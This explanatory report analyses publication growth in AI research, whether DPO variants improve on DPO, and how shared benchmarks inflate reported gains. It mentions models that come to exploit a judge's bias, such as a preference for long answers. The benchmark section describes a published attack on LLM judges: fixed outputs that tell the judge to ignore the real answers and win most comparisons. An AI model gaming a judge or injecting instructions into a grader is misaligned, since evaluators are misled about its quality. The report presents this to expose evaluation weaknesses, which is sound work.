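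That extra output was also concentrated. Li and colleagues looked at authors who had been in the top 5% by first-author papers in 2018–2020. Among those still publishing, average first-author output rose by about a third between 2021 and 2025, but the median stayed at two papers a year, so a minority must have increased their output a great deal. They may have begun to split their studies, but they may also have obtained better tools or more computing power.

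About three-quarters of the authors who joined arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Computer scientists who publish in journals and conferences also became more likely to post preprints. From 2010 to 2023, computer science papers on arXiv increased 12.3-fold, while formal publications in DBLP, a large bibliography of computer science, only doubled. Some of the growth on arXiv is therefore work that would previously have appeared only in a journal or proceedings.

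These data end in 2025, just before the steepest rise in the table of monthly submissions. Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author across open-access repositories in 2026. Output per author may have become more important since the data ended, or the difference may come from how submissions were counted.

### Whole and fractional counting

*Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that publication rates per author in AI more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year, which seems to contradict the finding of a flat average. Chen, Duan and colleagues come from the same university as Li and colleagues, and Bingsheng He worked on both papers.

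Part of the explanation is how people count an author's papers. Most people read a CV using whole counting, which credits every author with one full paper, however many coauthors there are. Fractional counting, the other common method, divides the credit for a paper among its coauthors.

If four researchers work in pairs and each pair writes one paper a year, each researcher has one paper by whole counting and half a paper by fractional counting. If all four work together on both papers the next year, each has two papers by whole counting but still half a paper, made up of two quarters, by fractional counting. The group produces two papers in both years, so each researcher's whole count doubles only because the author lists are larger.

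Something similar has happened in computer science. The next table gives the averages from Li and colleagues for arXiv:

| Measure | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per author, whole counting | 1.54 | 2.36 | +53% |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 | +80% |
| Papers per author, fractional counting | 0.58 | 0.50 | −15% |

Fractional output is whole output divided by average team size, so it falls when team size grows faster than the number of papers per author. Researchers have more papers to their names than before, but the field also needs slightly more people to produce each paper.

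The figure of 4.5 papers is higher still because it uses a different denominator. Chen and colleagues took publication counts from CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, and divided them by the number of faculty members in each area, counting someone who works in two areas as half a person in each. Students appear on many of these papers but not in the denominator. If a professor with three students publishes two papers a year, the rate is two. If the professor takes on four more students and the group publishes four papers a year, the rate doubles, although the number of papers per group member is unchanged. The figure is a reasonable measure of how much each professor has to supervise, but not of how much an average author publishes.

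Neither whole nor fractional counting can detect splitting, because both count papers, not studies. If the four researchers divide one of their two studies into two papers, they have three papers instead of two, and each researcher's output rises by half under both methods. Completing a third study would have produced the same increase.

Splitting can even leave output per author unchanged. For example, a field might have 200 people who carry out 100 studies a year and write one paper on each, an average of 0.5 papers per author. If the field grows to 400 people who still carry out only 100 studies a year but write two papers on each, they produce 200 papers and the average is still 0.5. The breakdown would attribute all the growth to the number of authors, even though every additional paper came from splitting. The same totals could also come from 400 people carrying out 200 studies and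 writing one paper on each. So although author growth accounts for nearly all the growth in papers, splitting may have increased a great deal or not at all.

### Other causes of similar papers

Two teams can reach the same result independently at about the same time. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues posted a preprint on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. A few weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported much the same finding. Both teams were building on the same recent ideas about how networks store information, which helps explain the timing. They trained their autoencoders on different language models, so the second paper strengthened the case for the method far more than a second report from the first team would have.

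Alignment research teams probably often reach the same result independently, since many of them read the same preprints and use the same open models. This is easy to mistake for copying. Dates on arXiv and OpenReview help somewhat in telling the two apart, but they show when a team made its work public, not when it had the idea.

Hiring and promotion can encourage real splitting. If a committee counts papers, four people who divide one study into two papers each get two lines on their CVs instead of one. Fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper among its authors, would remove the advantage of adding names, but splitting the study would still double each person's credit from a quarter of a paper to a half. Peer review adds another incentive. If every submission had an independent one-in-four chance of acceptance, a team with one paper would have a 25% chance of at least one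 acceptance, and a team with two would have a 44% chance. The actual gain is likely to be smaller, because reviewers may find the divided papers too thin.

There is less evidence that researchers respond to these incentives by splitting their work. Chen and colleagues used software to rate the tone of 405 discussion threads from a machine-learning forum on Reddit, and found that 71% of the conference-related posts were negative and 35% contained terms related to mental health. People with a grievance are more likely to post, so these percentages can't be applied to the whole field, and unhappiness about publishing doesn't measure splitting. Li and colleagues warn committees against raising their expectations to match average output, because the average has risen much faster than the output of a typical established author.

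AI writing tools reduce the extra work of splitting results across papers. If each paper takes three weeks to write, dividing one experiment's results between two papers adds three weeks of work. If a language model cuts the writing time to one week per paper, the second paper adds only one week. The same tools also save time for researchers who don't split their results, so a rise in output could just as well come from finishing more studies.

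The best-known estimate of that rise is by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025). They analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They detected AI-assisted writing by comparing the words in each abstract with those typical of human abstracts and of abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5. They took an author's first flagged paper as the date of adoption, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. Adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on two servers for biology and social science. They did not claim that AI caused the difference.

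Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, pointed out that this way of dating adoption can make output appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose an author writes a steady average of one paper a month, and a detector flags one paper in five at random. The month before the first flag can't contain any flagged papers. Months without flagged papers tend to have fewer papers overall, averaging 0.8 in a standard statistical model. Later months average 1, so output seems to rise by 25%.

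The problem occurs in practice. Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis with a useless detector that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". The apparent effect was about as large as with the real detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the distortion exists but argued that it is too small to explain the whole result. They identified adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compared the same people's output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024, so the flagged month was in neither period. Output was about 17% higher in 2024, and an equivalent test on pre-ChatGPT data found almost no change. The comparison has no control group, so a general rise in publishing could account for some of the 17%. A more cautious test, which included future adopters in the control group,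 gave about 7%.

AI-assisted authors probably published somewhat more, but by less than the 36% originally estimated. Nobody in this exchange examined whether the additional papers reported whole studies or parts of them. Kusumegi and colleagues also excluded the core AI categories, and therefore most alignment papers, to keep the boom in AI research from distorting their estimate.

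## Do the many variants of DPO improve on it?

Comparing DPO with its variants tests whether extra papers add knowledge, which a count of papers can't show. Researchers have published about 20 variants since 2023, most with a small change to the loss function, and have often reported higher scores than DPO's. If those gains were real and cumulative, the newest variants would be far ahead of the original. But under equal conditions, some variants are clearly worse than DPO, a few beat it by two or three points in particular settings, and none leads in every setting.

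### What the variants change

In each preference pair, call the preferred answer w and the rejected answer l. Let π(w) be the probability that the model in training assigns to the preferred answer, and let π_ref(w) be its probability under the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model. The central quantity is:

D = log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − log[π(l) / π_ref(l)]

D measures how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it starts at 0. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, D is log 4, or about 1.4. The loss for one pair is:

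DPO loss = −log σ(βD)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers choose β, a positive number, before training, and it determines how large D must be for the loss to become small. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.31 when βD reaches 1, which requires D to be 10 if β is 0.1 but 100 if β is 0.01. In theory, a smaller β therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

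DPO's loss keeps falling however large D becomes, so a model can go on exaggerating a preference that it has already learned. IPO replaces the open-ended loss with a target:

IPO loss = (D − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target is 5. The loss rises again if D goes past it.

SimPO addresses a different problem. DPO scores each answer relative to the reference model, but the finished model writes its answers without one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) They dropped the reference model and compared these averages directly:

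A = log π(w) / |w| − log π(l) / |l|

SimPO loss = −log σ(βA − γ)

|w| and |l| are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. Dividing by length matters because every extra token makes an answer less probable. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the log probability is −6.9 for a 10-token answer and −13.9 for a 20-token answer, but the average is −0.69 for both. γ is a margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's.

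Meng and colleagues also tested SimPO with each of its two changes removed in turn. On one model, SimPO had a win rate of 21.5% after an adjustment for answer length, against 15.1% for DPO. SimPO's rate fell to 11.9% without the division by length and to 16.8% without the margin, so both changes helped, at least in that experiment.

### Shared experiments and moving baselines

Meng and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with AI-rated answers. They started from two versions of each model: a "Base" version that had learned only to follow instructions, and an "Instruct" version that was the developer's finished chat model. They relied mainly on two tests, AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard (500 harder, technical prompts), and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. They encouraged other researchers to adopt these settings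 to make comparisons fairer.

Two later papers used UltraFeedback prompts, the 8B Llama model and both tests. They are Zhu, Chen and colleagues' (2025) *TGDPO* and Yuan, Yu and colleagues' (2026) *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, which introduces a variant called HyPO.

Each team reported beating DPO. Meng and colleagues reported gains of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, and Zhu and colleagues reported gains of up to 6.2 and 4.3 points. Xiao and colleagues, in *SimPER*, reported gains of up to 5.7 points over earlier methods on AlpacaEval 2. Yuan and colleagues reported an average relative improvement of 41.2%. This figure is much larger because it is a percentage of DPO's score, so a rise from 7.9% to 13.9% on Arena-Hard counts as a 76% improvement. Their average gain is 8.9 percentage points.

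These papers are too few to show how often variant papers report beating DPO, but they do show that a variant that beats DPO in one team's experiments may not do so in another's. Meng and colleagues tested IPO, KTO and ORPO on AlpacaEval 2, and all three scored below DPO in all four setups. The team noted that many variants had no advantage over DPO. A year later, SimPO scored below DPO on the same benchmark in the main experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

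DPO's own score also varies a great deal between papers. The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, from two papers that used the same four setups:

| Starting model | DPO, Meng and colleagues | SimPO, Meng and colleagues | DPO, Yuan and colleagues | SimPO, Yuan and colleagues | HyPO, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
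| Mistral-7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

In three of the four rows, the 2026 score for DPO is higher than the 2024 score for SimPO. On Mistral-7B Base, DPO gained 7.5 points between the two papers with no change to its loss function. Training settings and newer software probably account for much of the difference. Anyone who compared a new variant with the DPO score published in 2024 could therefore report a large improvement that the variant did not cause. Comparisons within one team's experiments are safer, and in those SimPO kept its lead over DPO in all four rows.

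### Weak baselines

Even within a single paper, a comparison is misleading if the authors tune their own method carefully and leave DPO on poor settings. Zhu and colleagues provide an unusually clear example, because they report DPO's results for two values of β. The scores are win rates with no adjustment for length, for Llama-3-8B Instruct:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6 | 21.4 |
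| DPO, β = 0.1 | 34.8 | 26.7 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 41.7 | 30.4 |
| TGDPO | 43.9 | 34.3 |

TGDPO uses an already trained DPO model to decide how much weight each token should have in the loss. It appears to gain 9.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.6 on Arena-Hard over DPO at β = 0.1, but it gains only 2.2 and 3.9 over DPO at β = 0.01. A poor choice of β for DPO would therefore account for about three-quarters of the AlpacaEval 2 gain in the first comparison and about half of the Arena-Hard gain. Zhu and colleagues used the stronger β = 0.01 baseline in their main results, so their claim avoids this problem. The 2.2-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is equivalent to about 18 of its 805 prompts.

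β is difficult to set because it does two jobs. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed that it also multiplies the size of each training update. The initial updates shrank in proportion to β across a 20-fold range. In a test with a simple optimiser and a fixed learning rate, the model moved furthest from its starting point at an intermediate β of 0.002. It moved less at 0.01, and it barely moved at the smallest values, where theory would suggest the most freedom. AdamW, a more common optimiser, hides much of this effect unless β is very small. A fair test of DPO therefore has to vary β and the learning rate together.

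Teams put very different amounts of effort into tuning baselines. Yuan and colleagues tried two learning rates and two values of β for each method they reproduced. Meng and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly. Researchers naturally spend more time tuning the method they invented, so a baseline can be weak without any bad intent.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

In the three largest comparisons here, the researchers were not promoting a new variant. Li (*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 2026) trained 20 methods, including DPO, with the same code, data and learning rate. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, 2026) tuned eight methods over the same range of settings. Spangher and colleagues, whose publication history appears in the previous section, tested a wider group that included reinforcement-learning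 methods.

| | Li | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Spangher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| Model size in the main comparison | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 to 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Settings tried per method | 1 | At least 24 | 27 |
| Main test | 1,319 maths problems | AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | 200 prompts per task |
| Scoring | Automatic check of the answer | GPT-4 models as judges | A 7-billion-parameter judge |

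(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them generally make it more capable.)

Li trained each method five times, for 100 runs in all. Each run had a different random seed, a number meant to change details such as the order of the training examples. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher and eight lower, roughly what one would expect if the changes made no difference on average. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, but no variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 38.2%, which was 11.5 points worse.

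Gorbatovski and colleagues found a difference between methods with pairwise losses and methods with pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, as used in DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depends on the gap between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. If the scores rise from 3 and 1 to 5 and 3, the gap is still 2, so a pairwise loss stays the same while a pointwise loss changes.

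On Arena-Hard with the 8B Llama model, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the four pointwise methods between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the type of method made no difference, the chance of the pairwise methods taking the top four places would be 1 in 70, since there are 70 ways to choose four methods out of eight. The same split appeared with Mistral-7B, but not on an easier summarising task, where all but one of the methods had win rates between 90% and 93%.

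Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity on raising or lowering the scores of all answers to a prompt, which doesn't help it choose between them. The choice of loss can clearly make a method about five points worse than the DPO family, but there is much less evidence that it can make a method better than DPO. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score, 21.5%, against 19.0% for DPO, but each figure has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the two ranges overlap.

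Spangher and colleagues measured how often each trained model beat the starting model. With the larger of their two judges, DPO won 69% of comparisons on both summarising and helpful-and-harmless dialogue. IPO matched it on summarising but won only 51% on dialogue. KTO won 57% on summarising and 59% on dialogue. No other method that learns directly from preferences beat DPO on either task, though GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, won 75% on summarising.

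### How large a gain could these studies miss?

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two methods are equal. Li compared 19 variants with DPO. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.26%. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points had a p-value of 1.3%, which would have been significant in a single planned comparison but wasn't after the correction.

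This is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but it makes real gains hard to detect with only five runs per method. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, and a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. Li estimates that the study could usually detect a gain of one point, which is hard to reconcile with ORPO leading by four points and not passing. Without the correction, the 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about one point to seven. ORPO may well be better than DPO on this test, and the variant papers discussed above mostly claim gains that Li could have missed.

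The number of independent runs is also uncertain. Li found that a software bug had caused runs with different seeds to use the training data in the same order. In the 20-method comparison, 12 methods finished with exactly the same loss under all five seeds, which suggests that the bug affected them. But DPO's accuracy varied between seeds in that comparison, and identical training should have produced identical answers.

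After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods three times each. IPO scored between 52.0% and 52.5% on GSM8K, while DPO scored between 48.2% and 49.6%. Every IPO run beat every DPO run, so IPO probably does have an advantage on this benchmark at this model size.

Spangher and colleagues could detect only large differences. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so two methods need to differ by roughly nine points before the gap is convincing. IPO's 18-point deficit on dialogue is well above that, but many other gaps are not. Their judge was also only 70% accurate. If its errors were random, a true gap of 10 points would appear as only four.

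### When equal settings are unfair

Using identical settings removes one source of bias but can introduce another, because the same value can have different effects in different loss functions. Li set β to 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, and describes the settings as each method's published defaults. But Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 for it, at least 20 times the value Li used. PyTorch's default for SimPO is 2.0.

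In SimPO's loss function, a model reaches the margin when βA equals γ. Li set γ to 0.5 and β to 0.1, so A had to reach 5. Because A is a difference between log probabilities, a typical token in the preferred answer would have to be e^5, or about 148, times as probable as a typical token in the rejected one. With the recommended settings, the required ratio is between about 1.2 and 2.1. No probability can exceed 1, so a model could meet Li's margin only by making the rejected answer's tokens extremely improbable, on average below 0.7%. Training toward that margin may well damage the model's other answers.

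SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence against the method. The unusual β probably doesn't fully explain the result, though, because SimPO did well with the same value on a larger model.

Spangher and colleagues tuned each method separately, gave each the same computing budget for tuning, and consulted the methods' inventors about which settings to vary. Their version of DPO collects new preferences during training, while standard DPO relies on a fixed set, and this difference may have given their version an advantage. On two of three tasks, their best value for DPO's β was 0. In the standard formula, a β of 0 makes the loss constant and the model learns nothing, so β must have a different role in their code. Their results support their version of DPO more than the standard version, which is the one most variant papers try to beat.

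Gorbatovski and colleagues come closest to a fair test, since they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. They also had to adapt some methods to fit a common framework. ORPO, for example, normally combines instruction training and preference training in one stage and has no β of this kind. The original version had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Separating the two stages raised this to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. In a further experiment, tuning the β that the team had added to ORPO gained another 3.5 points. These changes to training mattered far more than the choice between ORPO's loss and DPO's.

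### Model size and answer format

Rankings from a small model may not apply to a larger one. Li tested five methods on Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. An answer had to be in the expected format to count toward the strict scores, but not toward the flexible ones.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct solutions only | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
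| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The order almost reverses between the first two columns of scores. SimPO moves from last place to first, and IPO goes from leading DPO to trailing it by 2.5 points. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. LoRA made little difference in a test at 3 billion parameters, so Li attributes the reversal to model size, but did no full training run at 7 billion to confirm this.

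SimPO's lead at 7 billion parameters is not secure. It is 26 problems out of 1,319, and it comes from effectively one run per method, because the seed fault made the repeated runs identical. When the marking is flexible, SimPO drops to fourth, four points behind DPO, so the main difference at this size may be in how the models format their answers.

The models with 3 billion parameters show how misleading the format can be. In the original run, DPO raised the strict score from 10.7% to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score from 62.9% to 42.9%. A reader who saw only the strict scores would conclude that training had made the model better at maths.

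GSM8K is also an odd main test for methods that people mostly use to make chatbots more helpful. Li ran other tests at 1.5 billion parameters, where five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another on a harder maths benchmark and six scored within 0.47 points on general reasoning. On the reasoning tests, though, training on GSM8K left every method's score close to the starting model's, so those tests couldn't have separated good methods from bad ones.

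### Do the data matter more than the loss?

Li estimates that new loss functions have an effect of about one point and concludes that researchers should spend less effort on them. Training data are an obvious alternative focus. Spangher and colleagues summarise studies from 2023 and 2024, including work by Ivison and colleagues, which compared DPO with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in early RLHF. PPO was slightly better on several benchmarks, but larger reward models and synthetic data labelled for helpfulness also improved the results.

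Zhu and colleagues give a more direct comparison, although it wasn't their main purpose. They had Llama-3-8B Instruct write five answers to each prompt, then used a scoring model to choose the best and worst as a preference pair. They did this with two scoring models. Switching from the weaker to the stronger raised DPO's Arena-Hard score by 5.8 points, from 30.4% to 36.2%. Replacing DPO with TGDPO raised the score by 3.9 points with the weaker model's labels and 4.3 with the stronger model's.

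On AlpacaEval 2, however, the better labels lowered DPO's score by 0.9 points. These results show that labels can matter as much as the loss, but one model and two sets of labels are not enough to show which matters more in general. TGDPO with the better labels had the highest Arena-Hard score, 40.5%, so the two changes also worked together.

### The case for the variants

SimPO has the best record outside the paper that introduced it. The table shows the results of chatbot tests on models with 8 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are not adjusted for length.

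| Researchers | Starting model and test | DPO | SimPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3 Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 37.9 | 40.5 | +2.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3 Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 41.3 | 43.1 | +1.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3 Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 41.7 | 39.8 | −1.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3 without RLHF, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9 | 16.4 | +6.5 |
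| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama-3.1, Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 21.5 | +2.5 |

The results from Yuan and colleagues are especially useful because the team was promoting HyPO and had no reason to favour SimPO over DPO. Three other recent variants, FocalPO, TR-DPO and RainbowPO, also scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of the team's setups. But SimPO trailed DPO in all four main experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which used models already trained to follow instructions. SimPO plausibly gains two or three points over DPO in many chatbot settings, but it is not a safe replacement everywhere.

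A variant can also be useful without a higher peak score. SimPO doesn't use a reference model, and Meng and colleagues found that this reduced training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard version of DPO. KTO can learn from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are easier to collect than preference pairs.

Some variants may also be easier to tune. Zhu and colleagues trained DPO, SimPO and TGDPO until their losses stopped falling. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%, almost exactly the starting model's, and SimPO's dropped from 39.8% to 4.6%. TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. Comparing only each method's best score leaves out this advantage, which would matter to a team that can do only a few training runs.

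The strongest evidence that small changes can add up comes from combining them. HyPO changes one line of DPO's loss to keep the training signal from fading too early when the reference model favours the wrong answer. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues also used a SimPO-trained model as the reference and added a margin. On the two Llama setups, this combination averaged 8.9 points above DPO, compared with 4.7 points without the better reference and the margin. With identical training settings, HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons, so the one-line change seems to help somewhat on its own.

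Zhu and colleagues got a similar result starting from a Llama model without RLHF. SimPO had a win rate of 16.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and TGDPO reached 26.9% when it took its token weights from a SimPO-trained model. But both combinations rely on a model already trained on preferences, so they use more computing than the DPO baseline. To separate the benefit of the new loss from the benefit of extra training, researchers would have to give DPO a second round of training with the same computing budget. That is affordable at this scale, since Li's whole study of about 240 training runs cost roughly $705.

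## How does chasing a shared benchmark inflate reported gains?

A method can score higher on a shared benchmark without making models any better. Its inventors may have picked the luckiest of many attempts, found a weakness in the scorer, or improved something other than the quality the benchmark should measure. All of these can happen without dishonesty. Weak baselines, which exaggerated some gains over DPO, inflate gains further, but a strong baseline doesn't remove the other causes.

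### The luckiest of many attempts

Suppose 20 equally good training methods would each score 30% on an unlimited supply of prompts. A researcher tests each method once on a limited number of prompts. Chance moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 28.5% and 31.5%.

Any one method has a 96.4% chance of staying below 32.7%. The chance that all 20 stay below it is 0.964^20, or 48%, so about half the time the best score is more than 2.7 points too high. The average excess is 2.8 points, and it depends on the number of methods:

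| Equally good methods tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

An excess of 2.8 points is about as large as SimPO's usual advantage over DPO. Luck is unlikely to explain all of SimPO's advantage, because several teams found it in separate experiments. Luck could more easily explain all of the gain reported for a variant that only its inventors have tested.

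Readers can allow for luck if a paper lists all 20 scores. If the team publishes only the best score, it looks like the result of a single test with an error of 1.5 points, and readers can't tell how many attempts came before it.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Methods that share a base model and a set of prompts tend to have errors in the same direction, so chance separates their scores less. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The 2.8 points become 2.0 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.9 when ρ is 0.9.

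Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, applied this reasoning to public rankings. In their scenarios, picking the best of 27 related variants required the same allowance for luck as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how similar a developer's unpublished variants are. The correlation between variants is also easy to misjudge. In one family of five models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions but only 0.46 for the average score a leaderboard would use. That average gave two tests equal weight, and the smaller test contributed 91% of the chance variation.

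They then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the gap was too small to be statistically convincing, even without correcting for hidden attempts, so a claim to have overtaken the next model usually had very little statistical support. The top models may still be clearly better than those in the middle, since neighbours in a list of nearly 400 are bound to have close scores.

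Some attempts at a benchmark go unreported. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies do this and publish only the score they preferred.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model without telling the site. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. If 27 equally good variants had the same margin, the highest-rated would score about 20 points too high on average. Some of the gain from private testing is genuine, because real variants differ in quality and testing helps a company find a better one. Several of the researchers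 disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Using one test set repeatedly can inflate scores more than choosing once among finished methods. Suppose a team makes 20 changes to its training recipe, one after another, and none affects the model's real quality. Each change moves the score on the fixed prompts up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point. The team keeps the changes that raise the score, about ten of them, and reverses the rest. Each kept change adds 0.4 points on average, so the score rises by about four points if the effects are additive.

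Testing the final model again on the same prompts would reproduce most of this gain, because the team has adapted its recipe to those prompts. Only testing on new prompts would show that the gain is inflated. A whole field can overfit a benchmark this way if each team starts from the best recipe in the last paper and keeps whatever changes raise the score.

Few papers give readers much help in judging the role of chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

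### Weaknesses in the judge

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model identical to the reference scores 50%.

AlpacaEval's judge strongly prefers long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the reference model itself to be concise, and its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%, so changing one sentence of instructions moved the score by 41 points without any training.

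They corrected for length by fitting a statistical model to the judge's decisions:

P(win) = σ(model + b × tanh(length difference) + prompt)

σ is the same function as in DPO's loss. The first term is the tested model's quality relative to the reference, and the last is each prompt's difficulty. The length difference is in standard deviations, and b is the strength of the judge's length preference for that model. Because tanh levels off, a very long answer gains little more from its length than a long one does. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how the model would do if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

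For example, suppose a model has a quality term of −0.5 and a length coefficient b of 0.6, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference. On a prompt of average difficulty, its chance of winning is σ(−0.5 + 0.6 × 0.76), or 49%. Without the length term, it would be σ(−0.5), or 38%.

The correction removed most of the bias. The reference model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the ranking. This is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had benefited, deliberately or not, from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

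Corrected win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) presents a version of Llama-3-8B that can write to a requested length, and reports corrected win rates between 23% and 29% depending on that length. Some lengths may really produce better answers, but the six-point range is larger than most of the gaps between DPO and SimPO on the same measure.

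Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, deliberately attacked the judge with "null models", which return the same text whatever the prompt. Texts that praised themselves or told the judge to pick them won less than 1% of the time. A more elaborate text copied the format in which the judge receives the answers, told it to ignore the real ones, and added a fake comparison between two empty answers. Because both were empty, the judge tended to pick whichever came first, and the team had arranged the labels so that this counted as a win.

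This text had a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8%. Adding a string of near-gibberish, which the team found by automated trial and error, raised the rate to 86.5%. The best verified score by a real model at the time was 57.5%. The team developed the string on other prompts, so keeping the 805 prompts secret would not have prevented the attack. A similar text scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard, slightly above the best real model's score.

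There is no sign that papers on alignment methods get their wins this way, and anyone who read a few of the answers would notice. But the experiment shows that a win rate can be high even when the answers are worthless. Ordinary training could exploit a judge more subtly, because it reinforces whatever the labeler prefers, and the judge may be a model similar to the labeler. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post by someone who helped build several open models, says that some of those models scored highly on the length-controlled test but were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

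Researchers were still using AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard to compare DPO variants in 2026, so the known weaknesses affect current papers.

### Training data that overlap with the test

A benchmark can also leak into the training data. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests the reward models used in RLHF on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a point when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing earns 50%. Most of the top models scored between 60% and 70% when RewardBench was released, according to Interconnects, and within months the best had passed 90%.

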